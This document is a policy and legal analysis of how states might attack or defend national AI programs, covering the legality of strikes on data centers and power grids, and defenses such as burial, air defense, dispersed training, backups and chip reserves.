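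China may also have a reason not to carry out such an attack. Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to let the Americans develop the technology first, then copy it and put it to better use. In that case, bombing American labs would destroy the research that Chinese spies were trying to collect.

#### Graduated steps and remote sites

Hendrycks and Khoja propose a ladder of responses that begins with measures short of missile strikes. Each step would show growing alarm and a willingness to go further. If the rival continues and hardens its facilities, other states learn that its intentions are hostile. They argue that protecting an AI project would slow the rival even without an attack, because it uses money that could have paid for research.

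The early steps, such as espionage and covert sabotage, don't require hitting dozens of sites. A physical attack that delayed the whole country would. Destroying one data center could show resolve, but it would barely delay the country. It is hard to see a physical attack in between that would gain several months and remain clearly limited. The proposal therefore makes more sense as a way to send warnings than to impose a delay.

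Building data centers away from cities, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, would reduce civilian deaths but not the number of sites an attacker would need to hit. Moving them might also make an attack more tempting. Mueller notes that a state can strengthen deterrence by putting likely targets near civilians, because its rival will then expect a harsher response. Few governments would admit to doing this on purpose, but many data centers are already near cities, where their customers and the power lines are.

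Talks could reduce some of the risk. CNAS reports that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for more talks. Officials could use it to explain what they consider threatening. A formal limit on AI is much further away. In June, the historian Niall Ferguson wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) that he saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement. Mazarr would start with the two countries promising not to attack each other's AI programs, though he accepts that they trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough.

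### Is the use of force lawful at all?

International law has separate rules for when a state may go to war and how it may fight. A state that attacks only military targets and takes great care to spare civilians may still have started the war illegally.

The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against each other, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorize force, but it won't here because the United States and China both have a veto. A state can also defend itself against an armed attack, and many governments accept that it may act shortly before an attack that is clearly imminent. Mueller writes that a preemptive war, against an enemy about to strike, may be legal, but a preventive war, against a danger that might come later, usually is not.

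Hendrycks and Khoja claim that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could itself count as an act of war, which would make sabotaging it self-defense. This argument is weak under the usual reading of the UN Charter, because training a model is not an armed attack and a rival that finished one would still have to decide to use it as a weapon. The argument would be stronger if the attacker had solid evidence that the rival planned to use the system against it within weeks.

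The closest precedent for such attacks is Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor. The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter.

An attack on chip production would cause the longest delay if it came years before a project was complete. The threat would then be furthest from imminent, so a legal claim of self-defense would be weakest.

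A state that bombed a rival for stealing a model would have an even weaker legal case. Stealing computer files is not normally an armed attack, and international law does not allow states to use force as punishment. The victim could lawfully respond with sanctions or prosecutions.

### What may a state attack once a war has begun?

The law of armed conflict applies from the first strike between two states, even if that strike was illegal. Attackers may then aim only at people and objects that count as military.

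A civilian facility can become a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage, as Schmitt (2026) explains in *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*. This two-part test comes from a 1977 treaty that the United States never ratified. But the International Committee of the Red Cross regards the test as customary law, according to CCDCOE's *Military objectives*, so it would bind all states.

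#### The argument over data centers

The Iranian strikes on Amazon in March 2026 raised the question of how this long-standing test applied to commercial data centers. The Intercept (2026) asked whether technology companies that work closely with the military had made their servers legitimate targets. Buzatu (2026), in *Bombing Clouds*, answers that commercial data centers supporting military AI may qualify in some circumstances. The American military reportedly used AI to help find and rank about 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours, so the computers behind such a system could matter a great deal in a war. The military has not said whether Amazon's Gulf sites did any of that work.

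An attacker's intention can be hard to establish too. Just Security, a legal journal, noted soon after the first strikes that one may have narrowly missed a data center or damaged it accidentally while aiming at another target. Iran's opponents reportedly hit data centers too. According to SMEX, a digital rights group based in Beirut, civil society organizations reported that American and Israeli forces had struck at least two in Tehran, one of them reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guards.

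By autumn the discussion had spread to the war between Russia and Ukraine. *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) describes how both countries have also attacked data centers, and *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines the legal justifications for those strikes. *In the Line of Fire* (O'Grady, 2026) warns companies that working in conflict zones can expose them to legal liability as well as attack.

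These cases mostly concern what a data center does for an army today, but a training cluster may not produce a finished model for months, and its owner may then sell that model to the public. The cluster would probably qualify as a military objective if the armed forces had ordered the model. An attacker who only feared that a commercial model would someday have military uses would struggle to show a definite military advantage.

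The US government holds a broader theory, under which economic targets, such as oil that pays for a war, can be lawful if they sustain an enemy's ability to fight. Most other governments and many scholars reject this. The theory might cover a strike on a rival's AI industry or chip fabs during a long war, but China could also apply it to American companies.

#### Weighing civilian harm

Even if a facility passes the test, the attacker must cancel a strike if it expects the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. It must also take precautions, such as choosing the target that endangers the fewest civilians when several would give a similar advantage.

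Much of the supposed advantage of an attack meant to slow an AI program is the delay, so estimates of the delay affect whether the attack is lawful. An attacker that expected to gain a month by destroying half of a country's compute and interrupting hospitals and payments would have little advantage to weigh against the harm. A strike on a single military training cluster would be much easier to justify.

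Lawyers still disagree about what counts as harm. Deaths and destroyed buildings clearly do, but it is less clear how to count a bank's lost records or a week without online services. CCDCOE describes a related dispute over whether a cyber operation that only manipulates data is legally an attack. If it isn't, some of the rules that protect civilians from bombing might not cover it.

Defenders also have a duty to keep military targets away from populated areas as far as feasible. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers at War*, argue that peacetime decisions about where to put data centers and how to protect them may determine how much danger civilians face in a war. This supports the proposal to build in remote areas and counts against using nearby civilians as a deterrent. Moving military work out of shared buildings would also help, since a bank's data would be less likely to sit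 beside a lawful target.

#### Power systems

Power plants and grids have no general immunity from attack. The same test applies to them as to other civilian facilities, though nuclear power stations have additional protection because damage could release radiation. Noone (2025) uses the war in Ukraine to show why it matters what a facility supplies. He distinguishes Ukrainian strikes on refineries that sustain Russia's war effort from Russian bombardment that leaves millions facing cold and blackouts.

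The International Criminal Court acted on this distinction in 2024, when it issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian commanders and officials over attacks on Ukraine's electricity system. The judges found that even where a plant might have been a lawful target, the expected harm to civilians was clearly excessive. Schmitt's *Russia’s Strikes on Ukraine’s Energy Infrastructure as a Crime Against Humanity* (November 2026) examines whether the strikes were also a crime against humanity, a charge that concerns widespread or systematic attacks on civilians.

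An attacker would have its best legal case if it cut a power supply that served only a military training cluster. If it blacked out a whole region to keep the same chips idle for longer, the harm to civilians would grow much faster than the military advantage.

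## Can burial, air defense and dispersal protect an AI program?

No available defense would reliably stop a determined rival from damaging a national AI program, but several could shorten the delay. The cheapest are copies of the model at other sites, spare power equipment and contracts for emergency computing. Burying a large training cluster would probably add at least a year to its construction. Air defense needs interceptors that are already scarce, and dispersal makes training somewhat less efficient.

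Most data centers have no protection against military attack. Operators install fences, cameras, vehicle barriers and sometimes blast-proof windows, mainly to keep out intruders and car bombs. A security consultant quoted in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) said missiles had "not been the top priority".

### Burial

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues expect an underground data center to take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and to cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Building costs in 2026 suggest that their cost estimate is too high, at least for a site of today's size.

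Larry Hall, who owns the Kansas bunker company Survival Condo, told Jones that a new nuclear-hardened data center costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, twice as much as one above ground. But the building accounts for less than half of an AI site's cost. PitchBook's *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters* (2026) puts ordinary construction at about $10.7 billion per gigawatt in 2025, close to Epoch AI's figure of $12 billion for building, land and utility works. Doubling Epoch AI's figure would raise the total cost of a gigawatt site by about a third, from $38 billion to $50 billion. Even if burial made construction five times as expensive, the total would be $86 billion.

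Hall sells bunkers, and most of his clients want one smaller than a city block. Nobody seems to have built a gigawatt AI site underground, so his prices may not hold at that scale.

The bigger problem with burial is the longer construction time. Hall estimates that an underground site takes more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three above ground. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, a site that normally takes two years would take six to ten underground. The record for compute at a single site has been doubling every seven months. At that rate, a cluster designed to match the world's largest would have less than a third of the record compute if it opened even one year late.

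Cooling is much of the difficulty with burying a data center. Rock conducts heat too slowly to absorb a gigawatt for long, so the operator has to carry the heat to the surface and release it there. Electricity also has to come from outside, unless the owner buries a power plant and its fuel too. Burial therefore protects the chips better than it protects the cooling and power they need to run.

That is still worth something, because a lab loses much less time from a three-month power cut than from the destruction of its campus.

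Most existing underground data centers reuse old mines, caves or shelters, according to *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (Miller, 2026). The Swedish internet company Bahnhof runs one in a 1943 civil defense bunker about 30 meters below Stockholm. In Pennsylvania, the records company Iron Mountain uses a former limestone mine, where a steady temperature of about 12°C helps preserve documents. Reuse can save a lot of money. One company priced an existing 54,000-square-foot bunker at $45 million, or about $830 per square foot.

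But such spaces are hard to expand. AI servers also need far more power and cooling than the equipment in most old bunkers. Vogt and Kollars, two Naval War College researchers writing for the Modern War Institute, say a rack of AI chips draws over 100 kilowatts, compared with five to 15 for a conventional rack. An owner who installed a new generation of chips might have to replace the power and cooling systems too, which is much easier in a building with open land around it.

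### Air defense

A simple attack drone costs tens of thousands of dollars, while an advanced interceptor for the American Patriot system costs around $4 million. Defenders can use guns, jamming or cheap interceptor drones against slower threats and save their best interceptors for ballistic missiles. Brookings warns that even hardening, jamming and air defense together might not reliably stop a sustained campaign by cheap drones or protect the power supply.

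The owner of an AI site could afford the interceptors, since one percent of the cost of a gigawatt site would buy about 95 of them. But the manufacturer delivered only about 600 of the newest Patriot type in 2025. At that rate, supplying 100 to each of the 67 average-sized sites that hold half of American AI compute would take all of its output for about 11 years.

Other buyers are already short of Patriot missiles. Reuters' *Factbox-What is the Patriot missile system and why are supplies depleted worldwide?* (2026) reported in August that the Iran war had depleted stocks in the United States and the Gulf, that Ukraine was urgently asking for more, and that some European countries were keeping their missiles in case they needed them. A government would have to decide whether to protect a data center ahead of a city or an air base.

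Gulf states have long defended oil refineries and desalination plants. The analyst Jesse Marks, cited by Jones, thinks data centers should get the same protection instead of being treated as commercial real estate. According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), the United Arab Emirates is quietly revising its five-gigawatt AI project because the war changed its thinking about how and where to build critical infrastructure.

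American proposals since March have focused on regulation and backup capacity. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) recommends that Washington make AI data centers the country's 17th critical infrastructure sector, with federal minimum standards for physical and cyber security. No federal agency is now responsible for coordinating the response to an attack on the industry. The think tank wants $2 billion more for cyber and physical defenses by 2030, which would not buy much missile defense. President Trump's planned Golden Dome missile shield, announced in 2025 at a price of $175 billion, could cover some data centers, but it is meant to defend the whole country.

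China does not seem to have published a plan to defend AI sites against air attack, but it has experience moving industry out of reach. In the 1960s, Mao Zedong's government began building factories deep in the interior, some in caves, because it feared war with the United States or the Soviet Union. The program, known as the Third Front, was very expensive and left many factories far from their suppliers. More recently, the technology company Tencent dug tunnels into hills in Guizhou province for a data center designed to hold about 300,000 servers.

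Distance also protects the United States and China. Vogt and Kollars expect most American and Chinese data centers to remain in their home countries, where only the most aggressive attacks could reach them. The small Gulf states lack this protection because they are so close to Iran.

### Training across distant sites

Developers can also divide a training run among several sites, so that losing one doesn't stop it. Usually, each site holds a copy of the model and trains it on different data. After every update, the sites combine their results to keep the copies identical.

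For a model with a trillion weights, each site might have to send about two terabytes per exchange. Suppose two sites each need 20 seconds of computing between updates.

| How often the sites exchange results | Link between them | Time per exchange | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every update | 100 gigabits per second | 160 seconds | 11% |
| After every update | 10 terabits per second | 1.6 seconds | 93% |
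| After every 500 updates | 100 gigabits per second | 160 seconds | 98% |

A developer therefore needs either a very fast link or a training method that communicates less. Google DeepMind researchers published such a method, DiLoCo, in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of updates before the sites combine their results. In the researchers' tests on small language models, DiLoCo with eight groups of chips performed as well as the usual method while communicating 500 times less.

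The largest public demonstrations of low-communication training have been far smaller than a frontier run. In 2024, Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on up to 112 H100 chips across three continents. It reported 83% chip utilization when the sites were on several continents and 96% when all sites were in the United States.

Companies with fast private networks can split a training run among several data centers. Google did this in 2023 for its largest first-generation Gemini model, and OpenAI later did it for GPT-4.5. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it had linked new AI sites in Wisconsin and Georgia, roughly 1,100 kilometers apart, to work on the same training runs. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that a company could spread a ten-gigawatt run over about two dozen American sites if it built the fiber links.

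Dispersal has drawbacks besides the wait for data. With methods like DiLoCo, the copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so the model may learn less from the same amount of computing, especially with many sites. The developer also has to secure power, staff and permits in more places. A single very large training run is the hardest work to disperse, while small experiments and generating training data are the easiest because they need little contact between sites.

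#### When dispersal pays

If the lab that had 470,000 H100-equivalents on one campus divided them equally among five, training would be 10% less efficient, and a six-month run would take 6.7 months. If an attack destroyed one campus halfway through, the other four would finish the run about 1.5 months behind the original schedule. With a single campus, the lab would finish on time if it weren't attacked, but 2.7 months late if it lost the campus.

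In this example, dispersal saves time on average only if the chance of such an attack is above about 36%. A company that considers an attack unlikely will therefore keep its chips together, although a government worried about national security might still pay it to spread them out. The threshold would be lower if the efficiency loss were 3% instead of 10%, or if the company could get power sooner by using several grid connections.

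#### Data centers in orbit

Moving data centers into orbit would not protect them from attack, because rivals can track satellites and some have weapons that can destroy them. The chips would also come from the same fabs as those on the ground. Orbit does offer plenty of solar power and avoids local permitting, so it may eventually provide useful extra capacity. Google has announced plans to launch two test satellites by early 2027, and SpaceX wants to build orbital data centers on a very large scale. But a satellite can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space, and a gigawatt of chips would need nearly a square kilometer of radiators running at 60°C.

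### Backups and reserves

Storing off-site copies of a model costs almost nothing compared with training it. Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech quoted by Jones, calls duplication in different regions the cheapest way to protect data. He advises companies to pay for storage in a distant region even though keeping copies nearby is cheaper. AI labs have to weigh the protection that extra copies provide against the risk of theft.

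Spare transformers are also a bargain, since a full set costs about as much as one day of lost computing at the site.

A reserve of AI chips is much more expensive. Servers and networking for a gigawatt site cost about $26 billion. Leaving them in a warehouse would forgo roughly $19 billion of computing a year, at $1.95 per H100-equivalent hour, and they would lose value as newer chips came out. It makes more sense to keep the chips working on less urgent jobs and reassign them in an emergency. Under a contract for reserved cloud capacity, the customer using the chips could pay less in return for agreeing to give them up at short notice.

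This works only if those chips survive and few other labs want them at the same time. The American Security Project notes that a fully fault-tolerant data center duplicates everything, including power, cooling and AI hardware, and that the duplicate may need to be hundreds of miles away to survive the worst events. It recommends at least $500 billion of extra investment in AI compute by 2030, which would buy about 13 gigawatts at Epoch AI's cost figures. But companies already want more compute than they can get, so they would be tempted to use any spare capacity for ordinary work, even in a crisis.

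Stockpiling chips can do little to offset the loss of fabs. If the compute stock doubles every nine months, three months of deliveries equal 26% of the existing stock. For the United States, that is about seven million H100-equivalents, which would cost around $170 billion and delay the shortage by only three months. A program that might lose Taiwan's production for three years can't realistically store enough chips to cover the gap.

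Extra fabs would help far more, since even modest surviving production can halve the delay. But the country has to build them before it needs them, and they must have access to packaging and memory outside the area under attack. They are expensive because a $20 billion fab has to run near full capacity to pay for itself, though their owners can at least sell the chips in peacetime.

### How protection changes the choice of targets

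If a state protected its data centers, an attacker who wanted a long delay would have more reason to attack chip production. Fabs are hard to bury or spread out because each needs thousands of machines in one very large clean room, and a half-sized fab is a poor substitute for a full-sized one.

Protection makes the biggest difference late in a project. If the project already has most of the chips it needs, a protected data center lets it finish, and attacking the fabs is pointless. Earlier on, protecting the data centers saves only a few months because the project still needs new chips.

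The two countries would therefore benefit from different defenses. Protecting existing chips would help China more than the United States, because China has less compute to lose. The American program has more to gain from fabs, packaging and memory plants outside Taiwan and South Korea.

Dispersal works by raising the number of targets. If the average American site were half its current size, an attacker would have to destroy about 134 sites instead of 67 to eliminate half of the country's AI compute. But current plans are for larger sites. Vogt and Kollars list proposed American campuses of 7 to 11 gigawatts and warn that such projects concentrate enormous economic and military value in a few places. They think defense planners will have to work out how to protect these campuses.

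### Does protection make an attack less likely?

RAND's David Frelinger and Karl Mueller think an AI program could be protected. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), they propose that the United States make its AI industry resilient and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons quickly. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means surviving it with enough forces left to respond. The rideout strategy aims mainly to avoid a disaster on the way to AGI and keep as many options open as possible, whoever gets there first. It is not a plan to win the AI race or slow it down.

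The argument is that a rival gains less by attacking an industry that can recover, and that a country able to cope with its rival's new weapons has less reason to panic when the rival pulls ahead. Mazarr makes a similar case for hiding, dispersing, defending and hardening AI infrastructure. He argues that peace in the Cold War depended on each side's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. He thinks MAIM gets this backwards by making the first strike a routine part of deterrence.

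The comparison with nuclear forces is imperfect because a missile submarine that survives an attack only lets its owner retaliate, while a protected training cluster might bring its owner closer to dominance. If Beijing believed that an American project was about to produce superintelligence, learning that the project was safely underground would hardly reassure it. The United States and the Soviet Union had a related worry that missile defenses could let one side attack without fearing retaliation, and in 1972 they agreed to strictly limit such defenses.

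*ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* (2026), an anonymous critique of the Rideout paper, argues that China could interpret hardening as preparation for a breakout or for war. It also argues that resilience may not be enough if AI systems begin to improve themselves very quickly, because a country could survive every attack and still fall hopelessly behind. It adds that the strategy may not be cheap, since it would take money and engineers away from AI development. The cost objection applies much more to burial and missile defense than to spare transformers and off-site copies.

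The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* takes the opposite approach to Rideout. In its recommended scenario, countries delay superintelligence until 2040, make AI research public and deliberately keep their compute vulnerable, an arrangement it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". Anyone who broke the agreement would risk losing the chips needed to benefit from the violation. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise treat hardening as a warning sign. But vulnerability is a safeguard only if states can tell a violation from ordinary research. If they can't, they could attack any AI program by mistake.

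Whether to harden data centers therefore depends partly on what a government wants. Delaney lists hardened data centers and distributed training as sensible investments for people who would rather the United States race ahead than accept MAIM. People who prefer MAIM should want data centers that a rival could sabotage without killing many people. Delaney adds that the effort of protecting a project might let China catch up.

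Construction could be the most dangerous period. A rival that saw a huge underground data center being built would have perhaps three years in which an attack was still feasible, and might attack before the site opened. Spare parts, off-site copies and emergency contracts create much less pressure to attack early, because a state can put them in place quickly and they would help just as much after a flood or an earthquake.
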